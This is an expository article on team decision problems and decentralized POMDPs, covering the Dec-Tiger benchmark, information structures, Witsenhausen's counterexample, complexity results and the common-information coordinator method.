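# Coordinating a team whose members cannot fully communicate

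## The problem: one goal, several agents, different information

In a team decision problem, several agents pursue the same goal, but each sees only part of the situation and cannot tell the others everything it has seen. An agent is any member of the team that observes, remembers and acts, such as a robot, a network router, a sensor or a person. Economists, control theorists and artificial intelligence researchers have all worked on these problems, often using the same mathematics under different names. Control theorists, for instance, usually call an agent a "controller" or "decision maker".

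*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of two robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin alone, but a large bin takes both. Each robot knows its own battery level and roughly which bins are nearby, but not its partner's battery level or what its partner has found at the other end of the building. Constant radio contact would clog the office network and drain their batteries, so a robot next to a full large bin has to decide whether to wait for help without knowing if any is coming. Power grids pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. The control centre at each generator has only local measurements, yet its decisions can affect the entire grid (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012, *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*).

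### Teams and games

The mathematical study of teams began in the economics of organisations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Jacob Marschak wanted to analyse organisations scientifically and started with a deliberately simple kind, the team. He and Roy Radner later wrote the field's founding book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), which defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Radner's entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2018) adds that the members also have common beliefs, and places team theory between individual decision-making under uncertainty and game theory.

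Mathematically, a team differs from a game in its reward. A team receives one number at each step, which measures how well the whole group is doing. Every joint plan therefore has a single value, the best plan is the one with the highest value, and no agent has a reason to bluff. Mahajan (2014), in the talk *Decentralized stochastic control*, adds that in a team all agreements made before the start are enforceable. If each agent has its own reward instead, the problem becomes a game. Oliehoek and Amato point out that a game has no best joint plan, only equilibria, meaning plans from which no player gains by departing alone, and that there is no clear way to pick the best equilibrium.

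The assumption that everyone shares a goal is a strong one. Employees may well pursue goals other than their employer's, as the economist Groves noted in 1973, particularly when leaders lack the information to monitor them. Team theory sets that problem aside and studies the problem that arises when people share a goal but know different things.

### One agent that cannot see the state

The models for teams extend a model for one agent. At each step, the world has a *state*, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent earns a reward. An agent that sees the state faces a Markov decision process. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent gets only an *observation*, which is noisy or incomplete information about the state. The number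 of steps is the *horizon*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for anything it may have seen and done so far, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon.

Histories get longer with every step, so a policy that had to list an action for each possible history would soon become unmanageable. A lone agent can avoid this by keeping a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states given everything it has observed. Bayes' rule keeps the belief up to date. If the agent held belief $b$, took action $a$ and then observed $o$, its new probability for state $s'$ is

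$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid a,s')\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Åström proved in 1965 that the belief is a sufficient statistic. The agent can therefore discard its history and keep only the belief without losing anything.

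In a classic toy problem, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and listening identifies its side correctly 85% of the time. The rewards are −1 for listening, 10 for opening the treasure door, and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Hearing the tiger on the left raises the agent's belief in "tiger left" from 0.5 to 0.85. A second noise from the left would raise it to about 0.97, while a noise from the right would return it to 0.5.

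Beliefs also make it possible to plan backwards from the last step, a method known as dynamic programming. Let $V_t(b)$ be the most reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards if its belief is $b$. Then

$$V_t(b)=\max_{a}\Big[R(b,a)+\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t+1}(b')\Big]$$

where $R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $b'$ is the updated belief, and the value after the final step is zero. Take the tiger problem with three steps. On the last step, an agent that gives probability $p$ to "tiger left" expects $10p-100(1-p)$ from the right-hand door, and that beats the −1 of listening only if $p$ is above 0.9. A single noise is therefore not enough (the expected reward is −6.5), but two noises that agree are enough (about +6.7).

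One step earlier, an agent with belief 0.85 should listen again. The second noise will match the first with probability 0.745, so listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7. The agent should also listen at the start, and the whole plan is worth about 2.7. We can find this plan without comparing entire policies by choosing the best action for each belief at each step, using the values already worked out for the next step.

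### Several agents: the Dec-POMDP

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to several agents. One of their motivating cases was a pair of robots pushing a box, where time spent on messages is time not spent pushing. They named the result the *decentralised* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Very similar models already existed in control theory, and Bernstein, Amato and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1971 paper by Hans Witsenhausen. In the finite-horizon form that Oliehoek and Amato use, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple

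$$\langle D, S, A, T, \Omega, O, R, h, b_0\rangle$$

with the following elements:

- $D$ is the set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$.
- $S$ is the finite set of states of the world.
- $A$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action $a=\langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$ contains one action for each agent, and different agents may have different actions to choose from.
- $T$ gives the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The next state depends on what all the agents do together.
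- $\Omega$ is the set of joint observations $o=\langle o_1,\dots,o_n\rangle$. Agent $i$ receives $o_i$ and nothing else.
- $O$ gives the observation probabilities $P(o\mid a,s')$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $h$ is the horizon.
- $b_0$ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

With one agent, this model is a POMDP. When there are two or more, they do not see each other's actions. They do not see the reward either, because it can reveal something about the state. A modeller who wants them to see it has to include it in their observations. The model treats communication like any other action and observation. For example, one agent can communicate with another by marking a blackboard that the other can see.

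A policy $\pi_i$ for agent $i$ maps that agent's own history to an action, and a *joint policy* $\pi$ contains one such policy for each agent. The value of a joint policy is the expected sum of rewards when everyone follows it:

$$V(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,b_0,\pi\Big]$$

Although the agents carry out the plan separately, they may make it together. Before the start, the team or its designer can use the full model to compare joint policies and give each agent its part. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman call this "centralized planning for distributed agents". In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003) explain that, as a result, the agents know each other's policies while acting, but not each other's observations or actions. An agent can therefore work out what its partner would do after any given observation, but it doesn't know which observation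 its partner has had.

### Two agents and a tiger

Nair and colleagues put a second agent in front of the tiger's doors and so created Dec-Tiger, now a standard small test problem. Each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, and the team's reward depends on what both of them do:

| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
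| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The payoffs favour acting together. Even a mistake carries about half the penalty if both agents make it. When both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. Their errors are independent, so both hear correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. As soon as either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, each agent hears a meaningless noise from the left or right with equal probability, and the problem continues. An agent that was listening cannot tell that its partner opened a door. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) suggests that it would be more natural to end the episode there,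 or to let the agents see what was behind the door, but the benchmark does neither.

Researchers still use it. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) keeps the same payoffs and adds an unreliable communication link. Whenever both agents listen, they have a 75% chance of sharing their full histories.

### Who knows what, and when

A change like that alters the *information structure*, which specifies what each agent knows and when, but leaves the doors, the tiger and the rewards the same. Oliehoek and Amato note that the usual tuple for a Dec-POMDP does not fully specify the information structure, since the same tuple also fits a team whose members share every observation immediately. By convention, "Dec-POMDP" means that each agent can base its decisions only on its own actions and observations.

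Marschak and Radner had mostly studied static teams, where what each member observes depends on chance alone. Witsenhausen studied information structures in dynamic teams, where one agent's action can change what another observes, as opening a door does in Dec-Tiger. In his general model, which Mahajan and colleagues present in their tutorial, each decision maker acts only once, so a control station that acts at ten different moments counts as ten decision makers. The information structure lists what each one knows when it acts.

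Dividing information among agents does not always worsen the team's performance. In a small static example from the same tutorial, one of three cases occurs at random. One agent can recognise only the first case and the other only the third, yet their best plan achieves the lowest possible loss in all three, so they would gain nothing by pooling what they know. Whether divided information worsens performance depends on how the rewards link the agents' actions.

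According to Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in a paper also called *Decentralized stochastic control*, an agent in a team that acts over time knows at least its own past observations and actions, and at most those of the whole team. Many arrangements fall between these limits, such as sharing everything after a delay of $k$ steps or exchanging information every $k$ steps. In any such arrangement, an agent's knowledge has two parts: *public information*, which every agent knows and continues to remember, and *private information*, which is everything else the agent knows. Under a three-step delay, observations from three or more steps ago are public, and each agent's more recent ones are private. In Dec-Tiger, nothing that happens after the start becomes public.

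Public information is useful because it is also *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing the same thing. Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger hear the tiger on the left. Each then knows that at least one of them heard it there, but neither knows that its partner knows this. As far as each agent can tell, its partner may have heard the tiger on the right, and would then be unable to rule out that both agents heard it on the right.

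If a loudspeaker read out both observations in the corridor, the fact would become common knowledge at once. Without one, the agents' common knowledge is what they settled before the start: the model, the joint policy and the number of steps. It also includes the sharing rule, so each agent can rely on the others having received whatever the rule makes public.

### What hearing the tiger does not tell an agent

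Suppose now that both agents have listened once and the first has heard the tiger on the left. A lone agent would update its belief to 0.85 and have all it needs. This agent also has to ask what its partner heard:

| Tiger | Partner heard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 |

The partner heard the same side with probability 0.745 and the opposite side with probability 0.255. If both agents follow the rule "open the door away from the noise", they open different doors about a quarter of the time and lose 100 each time. The rule yields about −12 on average over all four rows.

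A better rule helps, but each agent is still unsure what its partner will do. Oliehoek and Amato give the best joint policy for three steps, in which each agent acts as the lone agent did. It listens twice, then opens the door away from the noise if both noises came from the same side, and otherwise listens again. An agent that has heard "left" twice is 97% sure the tiger is on the left, but there is only about a 70% chance that its partner will also open the right-hand door. The partner has a 25.5% chance of listening again and a 4% chance of opening the left-hand door.

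An agent also can't choose well from its belief about the tiger alone, because the best action for the same belief can change with the partner's policy. In the earlier example, the agent has heard one noise on the left. Suppose this is the last step. If the partner's policy is to listen, the agent should listen too, which gives −2, because opening the right-hand door would give −7.5 on average. If the partner's policy is, foolishly, to open the left door whatever it hears, the agent should open the left door too, even though it thinks the tiger is there. That gives −39.5 on average, compared with −84.5 for listening and −100 for opening the right-hand door.

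The single-agent belief update breaks down for a related reason. It requires the action taken and the observation received, but in a team these are the joint action and the joint observation, and each agent knows only its own part of them. Nair and colleagues address this by having the agent keep probabilities over pairs of a state and a history of the partner's observations, like the four rows in the table. If the partner's policy is fixed, each pair determines what the partner will do, so the agent's problem becomes an ordinary, though larger, POMDP that dynamic programming can solve. But the planner has to choose the partner's policy too, and the best choice for the partner likewise depends on the agent's policy.

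## Why divided information makes planning hard

A single agent can plan backwards, one belief at a time, because its expected future reward from a given belief does not depend on the policy it followed to reach that belief. Mahajan and Mannan point out that this fails in a team, where an agent's expected future reward depends on the other agents' past and future policies. Future policies determine what the others will do next, while past policies determine how they have already affected the state, and therefore what the agent should conclude from its own observations. The planner therefore has to choose whole policies for all the agents together.

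### Beliefs about beliefs

In Dec-Tiger, adding probabilities for what the partner has heard to an agent's belief is enough for the agent to plan if the planner has already fixed the partner's policy. Otherwise, the agent has to work out the partner's best action, which depends on what the partner believes about the tiger and about the noises the agent has heard. It also depends on what the partner expects the agent to do, and therefore on what the partner thinks the agent believes about the partner.

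Yüksel (2009), in *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern*, writes that whatever replaces the lone agent's belief has to include every agent's beliefs about the state and about the others' actions and, as the horizon gets longer, "the beliefs on the beliefs and so on". The team's equivalent of a belief therefore keeps growing, while a lone agent's belief about the tiger stays a single number however long the agent listens.

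### Actions that carry information

Agents that cannot send messages can sometimes inform each other through their actions. Suppose one of the office robots has no radio and finds a large bin that is full. It could leave the nearest door open, which doesn't move the rubbish but lets a passing partner know that the robot needs help. Choosing an action partly to inform the other agents is called *signalling*. According to Yüksel, an agent may signal how the system behaves, what it believes about the state, what it believes the others are doing, or what it will do next.

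Signalling can make a team much better, but it also makes plans harder to evaluate. The value of leaving the door open depends on what the partner concludes from it, which depends on when else the robot leaves doors open. If it leaves them open everywhere, the partner learns nothing from an open door. We therefore can't judge the action in one situation without knowing what the robot would do in all the others, including those that never arise.

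### Plans that no single agent can improve

A planner can avoid choosing every policy at once by optimizing one agent's policy at a time. It holds the other agents' policies fixed, finds the best policy for that agent, then moves on to the next, stopping when no such change improves the team's value. No step lowers that value, and with finitely many policies the process must end. The resulting joint policy is *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that no agent can improve it by changing only its own policy.

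Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, define this formally alongside global optimality. In terms of rewards, a joint policy $\pi^*$ is globally optimal if

$$V(\pi^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi)\quad\text{for every joint policy }\pi,$$

and person-by-person optimal if, for every agent $i$,

$$V(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi_i,$$

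where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. A globally optimal joint policy always meets the weaker condition, but the reverse is not true. Take two agents who each choose left or right, once, with these rewards for the team:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent goes right** | 0 | 1 |

If both agents plan to go right, the team gets 1. It would get 10 if both switched, but 0 if only one did, so agents who take turns improving their plans stop here. They would still stop here if the 10 were a million. A person-by-person optimum, where no agent can improve the result by switching alone, can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the best joint plan. A planner can compare all four joint plans in this example, but realistic problems have far too many.

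### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Witsenhausen published a very small problem in which signalling and person-by-person optima both cause trouble. Control theorists could already solve problems with linear state changes, a quadratic objective and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In these problems, if one controller makes all the decisions and forgets nothing, its best rule is linear in its observations. Theorists expected the best rules for teams to be linear too.

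In Witsenhausen's problem, the state is a single number $x$, which comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Two agents try to bring it to zero, and each acts once:

1. The first agent sees $x$ exactly and adds $u_1$ to it, which makes the state $x_1=x+u_1$. This costs $k^2u_1^2$.
2. The second agent sees only $y=x_1+v$, where the noise $v$ has standard deviation 1. It subtracts $u_2$ free of charge, which leaves $x_2=x_1-u_2$. The team then pays $x_2^2$.

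The aim is to minimise the expected total cost

$$J=E\big[k^2u_1^2+x_2^2\big].$$

The first agent knows the state but incurs a cost for changing it, while the second can change it at no cost but does not know it. If the second agent also knew $x$, it could calculate $x_1$ and remove it completely, at a total cost of zero. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that the same holds for a chain of any number of agents in which each inherits what its predecessors saw.

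Suppose first that the first agent uses a linear rule and scales the state to $x_1=ax$. The second agent's best response is to subtract its best estimate of $x_1$ given $y$, which is also linear, and the cost comes to

$$J(a)=k^2\sigma^2(1-a)^2+\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{1+a^2\sigma^2}.$$

Researchers usually study the case $k=0.2$ and $\sigma=5$, where two values of $a$ tie for the lowest cost, 0.96. With $a\approx0.958$, the first agent does almost nothing, so effort adds about 0.002 to the cost and the remaining error adds 0.958. With $a\approx0.042$, the first agent removes nearly the whole state, so effort adds 0.918 and the remaining error adds 0.042.

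Under Witsenhausen's alternative, a step rule, the first agent moves the state to +5 if $x$ is positive and to −5 if $x$ is negative. The second agent only has to tell +5 from −5, which noise with a standard deviation of 1 rarely prevents. The penalty is about 0.00002 for the remaining error and about 0.4042 for the effort. The total is 0.4043, less than half the penalty under the best linear rule.

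A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the bell curve. Unless it shrinks the curve to almost nothing, which incurs a large penalty, $x_1$ can lie anywhere in a wide range, and the noise leaves the second agent with an error variance close to 1. The step rule leaves wide gaps between the values that $x_1$ can take, so a noisy observation is enough to identify the right one. The first agent's push therefore both changes the state and helps the second agent infer it.

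A planner who starts from the best linear pair and improves one agent's rule at a time will never find this rule and will stay at 0.96. Yu-Chi Ho notes in a 2008 review of the problem that the best linear pair is person-by-person optimal. If either agent's rule is linear, the other agent can do no better than a linear rule.

Two levels are not the best number either. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list the improvements that researchers found over the years and add their own. With the exact value for the linear rule, the costs are:

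| First agent's rule | Year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | | 0.96 |
| 2 levels | 1968 | 0.4043 |
| 4 levels | 1999 | 0.190 |
| 5 levels, slightly sloped | 2001 | 0.1701 |
| 7 levels, slightly sloped | 2001 | 0.1673132 |
| 7 levels, slightly sloped | 2009 | 0.1670790 |
| 8 levels, slightly sloped | 2011 | 0.1669246 |
| 10 levels, slightly sloped | 2014 | 0.1669229 |

The seven levels found in 2001 lie at about 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. Having more levels shortens the pushes, which lowers the effort to about 0.132, but it also makes the levels harder to tell apart, which raises the error to about 0.035. The later gains are small because the outermost levels matter only for very rare states. In 2008 Ho reported a belief that nobody could improve on the 2001 result, but three groups have since improved on it. Tseng and Tang (2017), in *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's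 counterexample*, proposed another search method and described the optimal rule as still unknown.

### Is the problem solved now?

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly when the linear rule is best. If $\sigma$ is at most one half, it is best for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, it is best only if effort is penalized heavily enough, and the threshold for $k$ rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. Above the threshold, the paper gives the optimal rules for both agents. The threshold is about 1.98 for $\sigma=5$, far above the standard case's $k=0.2$.

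Lu and Li prove that below the threshold, the first agent's optimal rule is not *tame*. Tame functions include polynomials and anything made of finitely many straight pieces. If a tame function grows no faster than a straight line, its ratio to $x$ approaches a limit as $x$ gets large, but the ratio for the optimal rule never does. The ten-level rule has finitely many straight pieces, so it can't be exactly optimal, and adding any finite number of levels doesn't change that. Such rules might still come extremely close, and Lu and Li expect numerical approximation to remain the practical approach.

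The theorem also contradicts some of the numerical work. For $k=1$ and $\sigma=1$, Telsang and colleagues computed a pair of rules almost identical to the best linear pair, at a cost of 0.4185, and took linear rules to be optimal in this case. But $k=1$ is below the threshold for $\sigma=1$, which is about 1.57, so the optimum is nonlinear. Its advantage may come from extreme states that hardly ever occur, which a numerical search can easily miss. Lu and Li searched 106 cases below the threshold and found a rule better than the linear one in only 39.

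Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that no closed-form optimal solution of the general problem is known, even for two stages. With three stages, the middle agent has to read its predecessor's signal and send a new one with a single action. Even when Zhu and Başar restricted the signalling agents to linear rules, they found a case with three local minima.

We know how far from optimal some simple rules can be. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) proved a lower bound on the optimal cost and showed that well-chosen signalling strategies stay within a constant factor of it for all values of $k$ and $\sigma$. Linear rules have no such guarantee, because Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that the best linear rule can have a cost arbitrarily many times that of a step rule.

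### Counting the policies

When the actions and observations are finite, a planner could in principle list every joint policy and pick the best. To see how long the list is, take an agent with $A$ actions and $O$ possible observations per step. It has seen nothing before its first action, one of $O$ observations before its second, one of $O^2$ sequences before its third, and so on. Its own past actions add no further cases, because its policy already determines them. Over $h$ steps, a policy has to specify an action for

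$$1+O+O^2+\dots+O^{h-1}=\frac{O^h-1}{O-1}$$

different histories, so the agent has

$$A^{(O^h-1)/(O-1)}$$

policies. Dec-Tiger has three actions and two observations:

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need over two days to evaluate them all for four steps and about 12 trillion years for five. The number of policies is *doubly exponential* in the horizon, because the number of steps appears in an exponent of an exponent.

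A problem with many possible policies is not necessarily hard. A lone agent listening for the tiger has just as many policies as one member of the team, yet dynamic programming finds the best one without listing them all. The difficulty of planning for a team therefore depends on whether a similar shortcut exists for teams.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means efficiently. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is like NP, except that the proposed solution may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. A problem is *hard*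 for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

Planning for a team is hard even if each agent acts only once. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that this one-shot team problem is NP-hard, and Ho notes that they also proved the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem NP-complete. A map-colouring game illustrates why one-shot teams are hard. Each of two agents sees a randomly chosen country on a map, without knowing which country the other sees, and names one of three colours. The team scores a point if the agents name the same colour for the same country or different colours for neighbouring countries. If the countries are neither identical nor neighbours, any answers score. The agents can be certain of the point only if both have memorised the same valid colouring of the whole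 map. A planner who could always find the best joint policy could therefore tell whether three colours are enough for any given map, which is an NP-complete problem.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem becomes much harder when agents act over time. They asked whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least a given amount over a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. This question is P-complete for one agent that sees the state, PSPACE-complete for one agent that does not, and NEXP-complete for two or more agents.

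Their proof uses a similar game, but on a grid too large to write out. The starting point is a known NEXP-complete problem called tiling. Given some types of square tile, rules for which types may lie next to or above each other, and a number $n$, can we fill an $n$ by $n$ grid without breaking the rules, starting from a specified tile in the corner? The Dec-POMDP then runs as follows:

1. Chance picks two positions on the grid, one binary digit at a time. Each agent sees only the digits of its own position.
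2. Each agent names a tile type for its position.
3. The team gets 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling and −1 if they could not. Identical positions need identical tiles, neighbouring positions need tiles that fit together, and the corner needs its specified tile.

An agent doesn't know which position its partner has, so its answer has to fit the partner's answer for every position the partner might have. The team's expected reward is exactly 0 only if both agents follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. A single agent that saw both positions could name any two tiles that fit together.

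A small Dec-POMDP can represent a huge grid because a position takes few digits to write down. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, each agent sees 20 digits and the agents name their tiles after 40 steps, yet a policy has to cover more than a million squares. Instead of the full positions, the state stores only the latest digit, a count of the digits so far, and enough information to tell whether the positions are the same, adjacent or in the corner. The team problem is therefore at least as hard as tiling. It is also in NEXP, since an algorithm can guess a joint policy, write it out and calculate its value in exponential time.

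This result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption. NP-hardness would rule one out only if P and NP differ, and PSPACE-hardness only if P and PSPACE differ. Nobody has proved either condition. But mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. NEXP contains all of those problems, so an NEXP-complete problem can't be in P. Bernstein and colleagues add that exact algorithms will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. This claim assumes, without proof, that NEXP contains problems no exponential-time algorithm can solve.

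Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best joint policy remains NEXP-hard. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case of the exact problem. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the result also applies to teams. If later rewards are discounted, however, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by planning over a long enough finite horizon.

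These results all concern the worst case. Algorithms may still do well on many particular problems, and some types of team problem may be easier even in the worst case.

### When agents do not affect each other's part of the world

Goldman and Zilberstein consider two robots that try to meet on a grid as quickly as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. The state has two parts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, one for each robot. The problem has *independent transitions* if each part changes only with its own robot's action:

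$$P(s_1',s_2'\mid s_1,s_2,a_1,a_2)=P_1(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1)\,P_2(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2).$$

It has *independent observations* if what each robot sees depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. Obstacles that both robots can push would violate the first condition, because one robot's push could change where the other ends up. Flashlights would violate the second, because one robot's light could change what the other sees.

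If both conditions hold and each robot sees its own part exactly, neither can signal to the other, and a robot learns nothing more about its partner from its past observations. It can therefore choose each action from its current position and the time alone. On a 10 by 10 grid with 20 steps, a policy is a table with 2,000 entries instead of a table with an entry for every possible history. A planner can write down and check the smaller table quickly, and the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete.

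The remaining difficulty comes from the shared reward, since the best place for one robot to go still depends on where the other is heading. If the reward is the sum of what each robot earns by itself, this dependence disappears, so the planner can solve a separate Markov decision process for each robot. Goldman and Zilberstein also give polynomial-time algorithms for some problems in which the agents have to reach a goal. They find that allowing messages that reduce the reward does not change the worst-case complexity of any class they study.

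### When the affected agent already knows

In 1972, Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu found another easy case, in which agents do affect each other. They called an information structure *partially nested* if, whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent knows everything the first knew when acting. If the dynamics are also linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the best joint policy is linear.

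Yüksel explains that signalling has no purpose in such a team, because an agent that could receive a signal already has the information it would carry. The second agent can also work out what the first one did, so the problem reduces to one in which no action affects anyone's information. The cost is then a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the agents' policies, so a planner cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The planner can safely improve one agent's policy at a time, because a person-by-person optimum is also a global optimum.

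Witsenhausen's problem lacks this property because the first agent's push changes what the second agent observes, but the second agent doesn't know $x$. This gap in knowledge alone is not enough to make linear rules fail. According to Lu and Li, Bansal and Başar showed in 1987 that linear rules remain optimal in a family of similar two-agent problems if the cost contains no product of the two agents' actions. Witsenhausen's cost does contain one, because squaring $x+u_1-u_2$ produces a term in $u_1u_2$.

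Partial nesting can occur naturally where information travels faster than the effects of actions, for example if each generator's measurements reached its neighbours before the effects of its adjustments did. But it requires the affected agent to receive the acting agent's information without noise, and Yüksel points out that no practical channel can transmit even a single real number exactly in finite time.

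## The coordinator who sees only public information

Few teams satisfy partial nesting, but in many teams the agents share some information, such as yesterday's measurements or a signal that everyone can see. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how a planner can use this public information. An imaginary coordinator sees only what is public and gives each agent a *prescription*, a function from the agent's private information to its action. The coordinator is then the only decision maker and its problem is a POMDP, so dynamic programming works again.

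The paper appeared in a journal in 2013, five years after a first version was presented at a conference. Mahajan and Mannan note that other control theorists had already used variations of the idea, one as early as 1978, but only for particular information structures.

### One public bit and two private bits

Nayyar and colleagues begin with two agents who each act once. Each agent sees a shared public bit and its own private bit, then chooses between two actions. The reward depends on both agents' choices and on a hidden state, which may be correlated with the bits.

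An agent's policy gives an action for each of the four combinations of public and private bit. Each agent therefore has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and the team has 16 × 16 = 256 joint policies. A brute-force planner evaluates all of them.

The coordinator sees the public bit first, then only has to decide how each agent should act on its private bit. Each agent has four possible prescriptions: always take the first action, always take the second, match the private bit, or do the opposite of matching. That makes 16 pairs of prescriptions to compare for each value of the public bit, or 32 in all.

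The shortcut loses nothing, because the team's expected reward is a sum of two separate terms. If $c$ is the public bit, and $\gamma^0$ and $\gamma^1$ are the pairs of prescriptions for its two values, then

$$V=P(c=0)\,E[R\mid c=0,\gamma^0]+P(c=1)\,E[R\mid c=1,\gamma^1].$$

The first term depends only on $\gamma^0$ and the second only on $\gamma^1$, so the coordinator can maximise each term separately. Brute force instead tries every $\gamma^0$ with every $\gamma^1$. If the public signal had five possible values, brute force would have to evaluate over a million joint policies, while the coordinator would evaluate only 80 pairs.

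*The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) adds a second step. Everyone sees another public bit, each agent sees another private bit, and the new bits may depend on what the agents did at the first step. A policy now covers 4 situations at the first step and 16 at the second, so each agent has 2²⁰ policies and the team has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) joint policies.

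The coordinator works backwards. By the second step it has seen two public bits, which makes four cases, and it has already issued one of 16 pairs of prescriptions. It must account for that pair because the pair affects what the second public bit means. For each of these 64 combinations it compares 256 new pairs, which takes 16,384 evaluations, and the first step adds only 32 more.

### The general model

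The full model covers any number of agents and steps. Besides the state of the world, there is a *shared memory* $c$, which every agent can read, and a *private memory* $m_i$ for each agent. Both start empty. At every step:

1. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which depends on the current state and on random noise.
2. It chooses its action from its observation and the two memories, so $a_i=\pi_i(o_i,m_i,c)$.
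3. It sends some part of its private memory, its observation and its action to the shared memory. If $z$ stands for everything the agents send at this step, the shared memory grows from $c$ to $(c,z)$.
4. It keeps some or all of the rest in its private memory and discards the remainder.

The team decides before the start which items go into which memory. The sharing rule might be to publish every action immediately, or to publish every observation two steps late. An agent can't publish an observation just because it turns out to be interesting, but it can still signal if its actions or their effects show up in the shared memory.

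### Stage 1: define the coordinator

Nayyar and colleagues get from the team's problem to its solution in five stages. In the first, they define a coordinator who reads the shared memory at each step and chooses a prescription $\gamma_i$ for every agent. The agent supplies its private information and takes the resulting action:

$$a_i=\gamma_i(o_i,m_i).$$

The coordinator's own rule $\psi_t$ gives the prescriptions for step $t$ from the shared memory and the prescriptions so far:

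$$\gamma_t=\psi_t(c_t,\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_{t-1}).$$

Mahajan and Mannan explain a prescription as a policy with some of its inputs already filled in. If we set $x=2$ in the function $x^2+xy+y^2$, it becomes $y^2+2y+4$, a function of $y$ alone. Similarly, an agent's policy depends on public and private information, and once the coordinator fills in the public part, the prescription that remains is a function of the private part.

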